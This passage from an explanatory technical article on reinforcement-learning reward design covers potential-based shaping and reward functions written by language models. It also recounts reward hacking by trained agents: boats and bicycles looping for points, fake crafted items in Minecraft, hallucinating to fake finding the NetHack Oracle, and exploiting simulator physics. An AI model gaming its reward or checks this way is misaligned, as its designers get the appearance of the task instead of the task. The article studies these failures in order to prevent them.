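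Dharna and colleagues say the exploit was later patched but don't say how. *JaxMARL* (2023) describes a rewritten version that removes the shields and gives Protoss units extra health instead, on the grounds that shields recharge only after 10 seconds out of combat, which is unlikely to happen within a single fight. That may be true of ordinary play, but players who earn points for regrown shields have a reason to create such a pause. Rewarding only wins and losses would also remove the loop, though the 2021 work found this prohibitively hard to learn from in most of the battles. Researchers still use the same kind of reward. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, lists points for damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for a win.

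### The same problem on a few tiles

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) reduced the CoastRunners problem to a boat on a small looped track. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise and loses 1 point on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The designers want the boat to complete laps, so they also measure its clockwise minus counterclockwise movement, a number the player never sees.

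A boat that steps back and forth on a single arrow tile enters it in the right direction on every second step. It makes no progress but earns about 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points per episode, the same as a boat that sails around the track. The reward therefore gives the player no reason to prefer laps, whereas in CoastRunners the loop earned more than the race.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to move back and forth, which is probably also easier to discover than a full lap. Leike and colleagues concede that the test may seem unfair, since the player can't know that one way of earning the points is less valid than the other. The designer could subtract points for stepping backward, so that moving back and forth gains nothing. The next section develops this idea into a general method.

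Language models can make the same mistake when they write reward functions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid games, including one in which the player must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the player learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With their discount factor of 0.99, an endless walk is worth about 2 points, ten times the 0.2 they mention as a typical bonus for picking up a key.

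### Paying up to a cap

A cap limits the total reward from a loop but still rewards some repetition, which is useful when the player needs several of something. In the small example, the three rules give these totals without discounting.

| Rule for wood | Gather wood for 100 steps | Make the pickaxe, then gather wood |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every time | 20 | 19 |
| Pay for the first three pieces | 3 | 5 |
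| Pay once | 1 | 3 |

With any cap of 18 or less, the best plan includes the pickaxe, but a high cap can still delay it. Wood earns 1 point per 5 steps, while the table and pickaxe together earn 2 points in 15 steps. A player that discounts future rewards will therefore gather all the wood that earns points before starting on the table. With a cap of 10, it starts on the table at step 50, and in a game with monsters it might die before then. A cap is safer when it is close to the number the task requires, which is roughly how the OpenAI team set the quotas in its Minecraft reward table.

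### What the player must know when a reward pays once

Rewarding each achievement only once per episode ends the loop completely, but it makes the reward depend on the past. The player earns 1 for the first piece of wood and nothing for the second, even if the tree, the player's position and the action are identical. The state therefore has to include a list of what the player has already unlocked. With 22 achievements there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, although many can't occur because some achievements require others.

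The reward function can keep this list without showing it to the player. In the grid games that Wang and colleagues used, it keeps a record throughout the episode, so it can give a bonus only once. The player sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. If the player picks up a key, drops it and returns, the scene may look just as it did the first time, but the bonus is no longer available.

Suppose a player near the end of an episode has time either to gather wood or to drink from a stream. Wood earns 1 if it is the first piece, but in half of such episodes the player has already gathered some. Drinking earns 0.7, and the player has not yet done it. A player that can see the list of achievements already earned gathers wood when that would still earn the reward and drinks otherwise, averaging 0.85. A player that can't see the list and has no memory must make the same choice in both cases. Wood would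 average only 0.5, so it always drinks and earns 0.7, even when wood would have earned 1.

The designer can show the player the list of achievements it has already earned, or give it a memory. Sometimes the player can tell from its belongings, since a player holding a pickaxe has usually made one, but its belongings don't show whether it has defeated a zombie or taken a drink.

### Nothing for keeping or using an achievement

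The player in the small example has earned all 3 points once it makes the pickaxe at step 20, so it loses no reward if it loses the pickaxe at step 21. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for reaching the far side of a river. Swimming across takes 5 steps but washes the pickaxe away, while walking to a bridge takes 15. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is about 10% higher for swimming than for walking, so the player swims and loses the tool the designer wanted.

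A later achievement that requires the pickaxe, such as collecting stone, would give the player a reason to keep it. The player has no such reason to keep the last item on the list, or any item that no later achievement requires. Limited rewards in general have this weakness. For example, OpenAI's Minecraft player rarely placed the torches.

Rewarding the player for every step on which it holds the pickaxe would bring back the loop. At 0.1 per step with γ = 0.99, holding it forever is worth 9.9. If the next task requires giving up the pickaxe, that task must be worth more than 9.9, or the player will keep the pickaxe without using it.

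### How a one-time bonus can change the best plan

Wang and colleagues also point out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which course of play the player prefers. Suppose a diamond earns 10 and ends the episode, and the designer adds a one-time bonus for entering a cave because diamonds are usually found there. In one world, a diamond lies in the open, 50 steps away. The player could go straight to it, or enter a cave at step 20 and reach the same diamond at step 70.

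With γ = 0.99, going straight to the diamond is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.05. Going via the cave is worth 4.95 plus 0.82 times the bonus. Any bonus above about 1.35 therefore sends the player on a pointless detour. Without discounting, any positive bonus would do so if the player had time for both.

A one-time bonus of B can do only limited harm, because it adds between 0 and B to the return of any plan. If the bonus changes which plan is best, the new plan earns at most B less than the old one in the original rewards. In the cave example, with a bonus of 2, the player gives up about 1.10 of the diamond's discounted value.

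Several one-time bonuses can reduce the original return by at most their sum, so 22 bonuses of 1 could reduce it by up to 22 points. A designer can keep that sum small compared with the reward for the goal. For a repeating reward, the limit is the total discounted value of collecting it forever. If wood gives 1 point every 5 steps, that limit is 19.4 with γ = 0.99 and about 199 with γ = 0.999.

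## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps so that a player learns faster. Capping these rewards or giving them only once limits the harm they can do, but they can still change which way of playing earns the most. In 1999, three researchers described a kind of shaping reward that cannot change this. They were responding partly to a program that had learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles.

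### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm trained this program in 1998 to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for moving toward the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. It learned to circle near the start, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

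Suppose the reward is 1 point per metre of progress and the circle is 10 metres across. Each lap earns 10 points, and the bicycle can keep circling until the episode ends, much like the boat in CoastRunners. If the designer also subtracts 1 point per metre of retreat, a lap earns nothing.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tests the same mistake in two small grid games. In one, the player must find the only gap in a wall. In the other, the only gap is in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. Both games reward only reaching the goal. With an added bonus for every step closer to the goal and no penalty for steps away, none of 20 training runs learned the task. Without the bonus, 19 of 20 learned to reach the goal at least some of the time.

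The players with the bonus moved in loops in almost every test episode. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to about 2.0. A direct trip to the goal earns slightly less than 1 for arriving and about 1 in bonuses on the way, but discounting reduces both, so looping can be worth more.

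### A shaping reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) start from a potential function, written Φ, which gives every state a score. The score might be the number of achievements so far, or minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the player moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the game's own reward. They proved that, whatever scores the designer chooses, exactly the same policies are best with the added reward as without it.

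The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards over an episode. If the player passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does every later term except the last. This leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The player can't change where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same is true in a game that never ends if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks toward zero.

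The same sum shows what happens to individual decisions. The action value Q(s, a) is the return a player can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If we start adding at s instead of at the beginning of the episode, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s), so the new action value is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Okudo and Yamada (2021) write out this derivation in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, subtracting it can't change which action is best. In a state with Φ = 2, actions worth 5 and 3 become worth 3 and 1. An observer therefore can't tell from perfect play whether the designer used shaping, which limits what anyone can infer about a reward function from behaviour.

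If the designer forgets the γ in the formula and adds only Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a loop that gains 1 point and then loses it still earns 1 − γ per round, because the loss comes a step later and counts for slightly less. With γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth about 0.5.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping rule of a different form changes the best policy in some game. This form is therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the game's rules or rewards, but a designer who knows the game may have many others. In the cave example, a one-time bonus of 1 doesn't have this form, but it is too small to make the detour worthwhile. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such exceptions exist in every nontrivial environment.

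### Achievements as hints

In the small example, let Φ be how many of the three achievements (wood, table and pickaxe) the player has unlocked, and let γ be 1. The player then gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement and nothing for repeating it, as in Crafter. Unlike in Crafter, the player loses these rewards at the end of the episode, when Φ returns to zero.

| What the player makes | Shaping rewards when unlocked | Charge at the end | Total | Total if the charge is missing |
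|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wood and table | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The deduction at the last step makes the intermediate rewards add up to zero whatever the player does, so they act only as hints. If the designer leaves it out, the rewards become a goal of their own. This mistake is easy to make because the rewards look correct at every step except the last.

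The designer therefore has to decide whether each achievement is a hint or part of the goal. In a test of breadth like Crafter, every achievement is arguably part of the goal, so a player should keep the reward for each one. In the small example, where only the pickaxe matters, the reward function should give a permanent 1 for the pickaxe and use Φ to count the wood and the table. Gathering wood for 100 steps then earns 0 in total, and making the pickaxe earns 1. The OpenAI team that trained the Minecraft player wanted a diamond pickaxe but let the player keep its points for logs and planks, which made collecting those part of the goal too.

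With γ below 1, the player incurs some of the deduction gradually. At γ = 0.99, a step on which nothing happens earns γΦ − Φ, or −0.01 for each achievement already counted. These small deductions keep the discounted total at exactly zero however long the player holds the achievements.

Shaping rewards that add up to zero can still help because most methods judge an action after only a few steps, using an estimate of the return to expect from the state it leads to. Early in training, these estimates don't yet include the deduction at the end of the episode, so unlocking an achievement looks like a gain. This effect fades as the estimates improve. Shaping would not help a method that judged each action by all the rewards up to the end of the episode, because from any given state the remaining shaping rewards total −Φ(s) whatever the player does. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a common family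 of methods, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's starting estimates.

### Potentials that depend on the past

A count of achievements, like a one-time reward, depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Okudo and Yamada show that the proof still works if Φ scores the whole history of the episode so far. Each history's score is added when the agent reaches that history and subtracted at the next step, so it cancels as before.

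Okudo and Yamada use Φ = η × c, where c is the number of subgoals the player has reached in the intended order and η is a constant. A simpler method gives a high Φ only to the subgoal states themselves. In a building with several rooms, the player would then earn a reward for entering a doorway and lose it on the next step, even if it was going the right way. With a count, the player keeps the credit until the episode ends. Okudo and Yamada asked ten volunteers with no special expertise to choose subgoals for two navigation tasks, and report that agents learned faster with the count than with the simpler method or with no shaping.

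This is safe even if the player can't see the list of achievements. The cancellation holds for every possible sequence of events, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, so it also holds for a player that sees only part of the game. A one-time reward without the final charge can mislead such a player, as in the choice between wood and a drink. Hints may make the player's rewards confusing and slow its learning, but they don't change the best policy available to it.

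### Why learning can still be slow

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long a player takes to find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) demonstrated this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* with what should be the ideal potential, the highest return the player could obtain from each state. With this potential, the best action always earns 0 and any other action earns less.

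On a 25-by-25 grid, a player whose value estimates all started at 0.01 quickly found a short route and kept to it. When the estimates started at 0, the player learned quickly but took much longer to settle, and when they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't settled after 100,000 steps. If estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than expected, so the player has to try them all, possibly many times. The player may stick with a poor action if estimates start too low, because even that action looks better than expected.

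Adding the same constant to Φ in every state except the end can fix the mismatch. This raises or lowers the reward for every ordinary step by the same amount without changing which states the designer prefers. In a second grid experiment, with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tried three starting estimates and several constants. Only the constant that matched the starting estimate led the player to the best route within 250,000 steps.

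The size of Φ matters too. Suppose the wood and the table are hints worth 1 each, and making the pickaxe earns a permanent 1 and ends the episode. On that last step the player gains 1 for the pickaxe and loses the 2 from the hints, a total of −1. Making the pickaxe is still the best plan, but the last step looks like a mistake to a learner that judges steps one at a time. Müller and Kudenko's analysis implies that the largest potential should stay below the reward for the goal if the estimates start at zero. With hints of 0.4 each, the last step would earn 0.2.

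### Time limits

An episode interrupted by a time limit may or may not count as finished. Müller and Kudenko set Φ to zero whenever an episode stopped, including when it reached its 250-step limit. In one version of their grid game, the player lost 1 point per step, and the constant that offset this loss was about −20. The player therefore received roughly 20 points whenever time ran out, wherever it was. In some runs, the player learned to return to the places where it had received these points and never found the goal, while in others it learned the task very quickly.

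Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead left Φ at its usual value when time ran out, after 324 steps. The shaping rewards then don't cancel perfectly, but with γ = 0.99 the remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential. This makes sense if the time limit exists only for convenience in training and the learner estimates what would have happened next. If the limit is a real part of the game, as in the 100-step example, Φ should be zero when time runs out. Showing the player how much time is left would probably also help, so that it doesn't credit its location for a reward that came from time running out.

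### Potentials that lead into walls and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's main experiment compared two potentials in their wall and lava games. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. The player saw a patch of either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares and had no memory. The researchers chose their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance and ran each condition ten times, with 3 million steps per run. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the player reached the goal, averaged over training.

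| Game and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 56% | 45% | 84% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 44% | 45% | 79% |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 94% | 82% | 65% |

In the lava game, players without shaping failed mostly because they couldn't find the gap. Shaping by shortest-path distance guides players toward it, while straight-line distance often points them at the lava. Shortest-path shaping has only a borderline advantage over no shaping with the larger view (p = 0.0499), but a clearer one with the smaller view (p = 0.007). Computing the shortest path requires the full map, which the designer may not have in a larger game.

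Shaping also caused more deaths early in training. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of training episodes ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest path and 53.3% with straight-line distance. Both potentials are negative until the episode ends, when they become zero, so ending the episode in any way brings a reward. With straight-line distance, a player halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total in shaping rewards, so lava is never the best choice, but a player early in training hasn't learned that yet.

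In the wall game with the smaller view, three of the ten players with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for every step spent away from the goal. They added a constant to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs failed in the same way, so the cause is still unknown. The average drop from 94% to 65% is also too uncertain to count as established (p = 0.22). Khabibullaev and Dandekar had expected shaping to help more when the player sees less, but their planned test found no clear difference.

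### Letting a vision-language model supply the potential

Writing a good potential can take as much expertise as writing a good reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) instead used a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge progress. They tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave.

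During training, the model receives pairs of camera images with a short description of the goal and chooses the image that shows more progress. A second, smaller network learns a score r for each image that fits these choices, so that the chance of preferring image i to image j is

P(i over j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))).

Müller and Kudenko map the score to the range 0 to 0.9 and use it as Φ. They chose 0.9 so that the reward of 1 for reaching the goal outweighs the potential the player loses on reaching it. Φ changes as new choices arrive, which the theorem allows. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms of the sum still cancel if each state keeps the score it had when the player was there.

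The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they did poorly on some tasks. They were right 75.3% of the time for the microwave and 59.4% for the button, but only 47.7% for a drawer and 48.5% for a door, which is worse than the 49.5% they would have scored by always choosing the first image. On the four tasks with simpler scenes, the model preferred the second image in at least 80% of comparisons.

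Even so, in all seven tasks, players with this potential learned faster on average than players with only the sparse reward, although the gains for the drawer and the door were slight. Müller and Kudenko also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses a learned score directly as a reward. It did about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, where the model's mistakes became part of the player's goal. Each method had only five runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

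To test how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that chose correctly a fixed percentage of the time, then trained 20 players to open the door at each accuracy level. Choices that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. Even when every choice was wrong, players eventually learned the task and did better than players without shaping. That supports the theorem, but it also suggests that some of the benefit comes from exploring more and depends little on the model's information about the task.

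Applying the guarantees for a changing potential takes extra care in practice. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that modern training systems store old experiences, rely on learned value estimates and rescale rewards, and that researchers don't yet know how fast a shaping reward can change before it destabilizes learning. Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards for stored experiences after every update of Φ.

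### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the whole reward function as code. Wang and colleagues, whose reward of 0.02 points per forward step taught a player to walk in circles, had a language model do this for nine grid games and four simulated robot tasks. They didn't restrict the rewards to the potential-based form, so the rewards could have changed which policy was best.

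They compared a single attempt by Claude Haiku 4.5 with a process allowing up to three revisions. Before each revision, a player trained for 500 episodes, and the language model received the results with a warning about any likely fault. For example, one automatic check flagged an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. These are the success rates over the last 100 training episodes in four of the games, averaged over ten runs.

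| Game | No shaping | One attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The functions failed in two main ways. Some gave small rewards on every step, which added up until they outweighed the reward for finishing. Others used the game's programming interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions or by relying on information the game doesn't provide. Less often, the added rewards were too small to have any effect. Success depended much more on which function the model wrote than on luck in training. When Wang and colleagues trained players on every combination of five functions and five random starts in the 8-by-8 game, the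 choice of function explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

The warnings themselves may not have caused the improvement after revision. When the language model received only the numbers from the trial, success fell to 68.6% in the 8-by-8 game and 11.5% in the corridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without specific warnings, brought success back up to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three models the list and a full description of the interface from the start. Claude Opus 5's first attempts then succeeded 91.1% of the time in the 8-by-8 game, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 99.5%. The interface errors disappeared, and revision made no statistically reliable difference for any model in either game.

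The automatic check could also make the reward function worse. Simulated running tasks have no defined success event, so the success rate was always zero while the reward was high. The check flagged this as a problem every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. In the corridor game, three runs without the check averaged 100% success and three runs with it averaged 71%, but with so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

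It would be safer for the language model to write only Φ, and for fixed code to compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and set Φ to zero at the end of each episode. A badly chosen Φ then couldn't make walking in circles the best plan, though it could still slow learning or lead a player into lava early in training.

### Novelty bonuses and the player that watched the flowers

Unlike these methods, a novelty bonus doesn't require any idea of what progress looks like, because it rewards the player for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. In 2023, Peter Whidden trained a player for the game Pokémon Red with a reward for any screen that differed enough from the ones it had already seen. The player stopped exploring and stayed in a part of the first town with animated flowers, water and a character walking about. The animation kept producing new screens, so the player earned more reward by standing there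 than by travelling.

Whidden raised the number of pixels that had to change before a screen counted as new, so that the animations alone no longer qualified. The player then resumed exploring. This fixed one known distraction, but a larger animation could still pass the new threshold, and a higher threshold may also miss new places that look like ones already seen.

Researchers call the general difficulty the noisy TV problem, after a player that stays in front of a television showing random images. One widely used bonus, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to predict the output of a second network with random, fixed settings. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens. The weight given to the bonus matters a great deal. In a 5-by-5 version of the key-and-door game, Wang and colleagues found that players succeeded almost every time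 without a bonus, 13.2% of the time with RND at a weight of 0.1, and every time at 0.01.

A novelty bonus depends on everything the player has seen in training, so it is not already in the form of a difference between two potentials. Forbes and colleagues tested several ways of converting it into a form that preserves the best policy. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that players hardly ever find any without a bonus. In this game, the novelty bonus RND tends to make players seek out danger when used alone, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

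The most direct conversion lets the player collect bonuses throughout the episode and takes them all back on the last step. Discounting greatly reduces the weight of that step, so the deduction has to be very large. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling bonuses with a discounted value of 1 requires a deduction of about 23,000. In Forbes and colleagues' tests, players trained this way never scored a point. Taking each bonus back after a single step avoided such a large deduction, but those players still scored significantly less than players with plain RND.

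Another approach shrinks the bonus steadily until it reaches zero halfway through training. Players did well at first, but as the bonus ran out, their scores fell and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, keeps separate value estimates for the game's points and for the bonus. If, on points alone, an action looks worse than the player's usual play, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to make the action look worse overall. If the action looks at least as good on points alone, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action also looks at least as good overall. The total bonus can then depend on what the player does, which the potential-based form rules out.

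All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than plain RND over 20 runs each. The best version, which phased in the corrections gradually, did so by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). But the guarantee assumes accurate value estimates, and a player that has hardly ever scored has little data to base them on. Phasing in the corrections gives the estimates time to improve, but it also lets the bonus mislead the player early in training, as it can in plain RND.

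## Checking that an achievement was really earned

The guarantees for shaping rewards don't cover whether the game's own reward is correct. If the game rewards achievements that never happened, good shaping only helps the player learn to get those rewards faster. The weak point is often the achievement check, the code that decides whether an achievement has occurred. It tests for evidence, such as an item in the player's inventory, and the reward function gives the reward whenever that evidence appears, even if the player got there in a way the designer didn't intend.

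### What a check can read

A check can use the screen, the inventory or the game's own record of events. Any of these sources can falsely indicate an achievement or miss a real one.

| Evidence | How it can mislead | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | Something else looks the same | Anything hidden from view or drawn differently |
| The inventory | The player found the item instead of making it | An item the player used up at once |
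| The game's record of events | The event happened, but something else caused it | Events the game doesn't record |

Sometimes a designer can't change the game's code and has to check achievements from the screen. This kind of check is the easiest to fool, even when a person does it. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips of a robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The people saw the scene from only one angle and couldn't tell the difference. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

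The inventory gives more direct evidence of an achievement, but a player can have an item without having made it. OpenAI's Minecraft agent sometimes came across villages and took rare items from their chests. If a designer wants the agent to learn toolmaking, checking only for a tool in the inventory would also reward it for taking one from a chest.

The record of events is usually the best evidence, because the code that carries out an event can also log it. In the small example, the code that uses up the wood and creates the table could also log that the player made a table. This requires access to the game's code, and the record still omits any events that the programmers didn't think to include.

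### Minecraft items that nobody crafted

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI Minecraft player that uses a mouse and keyboard, as people do. Many earlier projects gave the player a single command for crafting an item. VPT's player had to open the inventory and drag materials into a grid, or click on the item in a recipe book, which fills the grid automatically.

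According to Dharna and colleagues, the recipe book had a fault. If the player clicked on an item and closed the inventory before the game had filled the grid, the item could still appear in the inventory. The player had used no materials, the game didn't count the item as crafted, and the player couldn't use it for anything. But the reward function detected that the player had obtained the item and gave a reward. A check based on the game's crafting events would have given none. A single crafting command would probably have avoided the problem too, since it doesn't involve the recipe book.

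The fault can trap a player because a fake table earns the same reward as a real one but can't be used to make a pickaxe. Suppose the small example has this fault, so that a player with wood at step 5 can get a fake table at step 6. The table and the pickaxe each earn 1, once per episode, and γ is 0.99. Leaving out the reward for wood, the plans are worth the following.

| Plan | Discounted reward |
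|---|---|
| Real table only | 0.90 |
| Fake table only | 0.94 |
| Real table, then pickaxe | 1.72 |
| Fake table, then real table, then pickaxe | 1.75 |

For a player that never manages to make a pickaxe, the fake table is slightly better than the real one. The real table is better once it leads to a pickaxe more than about 4.5% of the time. A player's skill at the start of reinforcement learning can therefore determine whether it learns to choose the fake table.

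OpenAI's two starting models differed in this way. Baker and colleagues trained the broad model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the people they hired to play made 5.44. At that rate, the model would make a real table in about one in 30 of the ten-minute episodes used for reinforcement learning. They trained the early-game model by further training the broad model on videos of people starting new worlds, found with search terms such as "let's play episode 1". This kind of extra training taught models to make stone tools, so real tables could lead to further rewards from the start. Dharna and colleagues report that the broad model learned to exploit the fault and the early-game model did not.

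The researchers suspected that the fault was the main reason the broad model stalled, but Dharna and colleagues do not mention anyone repairing the check and retraining the model. Their account is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published results. They say the broad model failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe, but in the published runs it mined iron ore and made furnaces, which requires a real table and real pickaxes. They may be describing other runs, or the fault may have affected a later item.

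Dharna and colleagues also suggest that a skilled player that rediscovered the trick would drop it, because fake items lead nowhere. That is true if the player fakes the table instead of making one. In the example, though, the best plan is to fake the table for a quick point, then make a real one to get the pickaxe. The player reaches the designer's goal, but the fault remains, and the reward includes a point for a table that didn't exist.

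### The hallucinated Oracle in NetHack

A standard task in the NetHack Learning Environment is to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The player earns 50 points for standing near her and nothing before that. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) was the first paper to report real progress on the task without human demonstrations.

They first built an additional reward from a language model's preferences. NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers showed the language model Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of these messages and asked which one suggested better progress, allowing it to choose neither. A smaller network then learned a score for each message from those choices, much as Müller and Kudenko's network did from pairs of images. The player received this score as a reward only for messages in the top half. Repeats within an episode earned less,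 with a message's second appearance worth an eighth of its first. The researchers added this reward to the 50 points for finding the Oracle.

The player trained on the sum passed the check in about 30% of episodes, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine.

1. Survive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
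2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate.
3. Let another monster come close, and stay beside it without fighting back.
4. Wait for that monster to look like the Oracle.

The last step works because hallucination makes every monster look like another, randomly chosen one. D'Oro (2023), in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, explains that the check looks for the Oracle's symbol on the displayed map, in a square near the player's, regardless of which monster is really there. D'Oro calls this exploit wireheading, meaning that the player interferes with the signal from which its reward is computed.

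*Motif* gives a success rate of about 30%, averaged over ten training runs, and D'Oro gives the same figure. Dharna and colleagues give 40% without explaining the difference. The higher number may come from Martin Klissarov, who contributed to their collection, but the figure in *Motif* is safer to use.

The language model's preferences probably helped the player stumble on the first half of this long routine. The highest-scoring messages included reports of killing newts and other weak monsters, as well as offers to eat a corpse. A player that collects these messages gets plenty of practice at surviving, killing monsters and standing on their corpses.

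### Rewards that were harmless apart

Klissarov and colleagues call this outcome misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that cause no trouble separately lead to unwanted behaviour when added together. Neither reward alone ever led a player to the Oracle or to the trick. A player trained only on the 50 points for the Oracle learned nothing, while one trained only on the language model's reward played cautiously and gained experience before going deeper. The cautious player also killed its pet in about 33% of episodes, though this varied a great deal between runs, compared with 99% for a player trained on the game's score.

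The name accurately describes what happened, but it can mislead readers about the cause. The 50-point reward was harmless by itself only because nobody could earn it. Its check was always faulty, and the language model's reward gave the player the survival skills it needed to exploit that fault. D'Oro makes much the same point when he writes that the added abilities gave the player more ways to exploit the task reward. A designer therefore can't establish that a combination of rewards is safe by testing each one separately, especially if one of them has never been earned.

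Small changes to the language model's instructions also mattered. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt that meant nearly the same thing. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which was more likely to show improvement and invited comments on uncertainty. With this prompt, the player went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The choice of prompt made no significant difference when the task was to raise the game's score. If the researchers had tried only the second prompt, they might never have noticed the faulty check.

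They then changed the task so that success counted only if the player wasn't hallucinating. Players with both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often than they had passed the original check, so part of Motif's apparent success reflected real ability. The new condition excludes hallucinated successes, but it also excludes cases where a player reaches the real Oracle while hallucinating. Reading the nearby character's true identity from the game's memory would avoid both mistakes.

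### Environments that allow what nobody intended

A check can detect an event correctly and still reward the wrong thing if the player can cause the event in a way the designer didn't consider. In StarCraft, for example, learning players ran out of bounds and let the game's built-in program fight for them. The designers had assumed that the learning players would control their units for the whole battle.

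The team was training without intermediate rewards, so this exploit had nothing to do with the points for damage that led other players to farm regrowing shields. The wins were genuine, so checking them more carefully wouldn't have helped. Instead of changing the boundary, the team could have counted a win only if the learning players had given all the orders.

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, two teams played in a simulated world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. After the researchers enclosed the world, which had been an endless plain, the teams developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But the players also found faults in the simulated physics.

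- The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use them. The designers had assumed that walls were solid.
- The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The designers had assumed that players needed to stand on the ground to move, but the simulation let them push themselves along wherever they were.

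Dharna and colleagues offer no fix for either fault. The cause of the box riding suggests letting players push themselves only while they are touching the floor. Ramps that leave the play area could be put back inside. Both tricks helped the players win, so the check for whether the seekers could see a hider was working properly. The tricks count as failures because the researchers wanted strategies that a person might use in an ordinary room.

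The 2018 Doom experiment went further by imitating the game itself. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded play from Doom, a shooting game, and trained two neural networks on the recordings. One compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and the other predicted what would come next. Together, the networks formed a learned simulator in which a player could train without running the real game.

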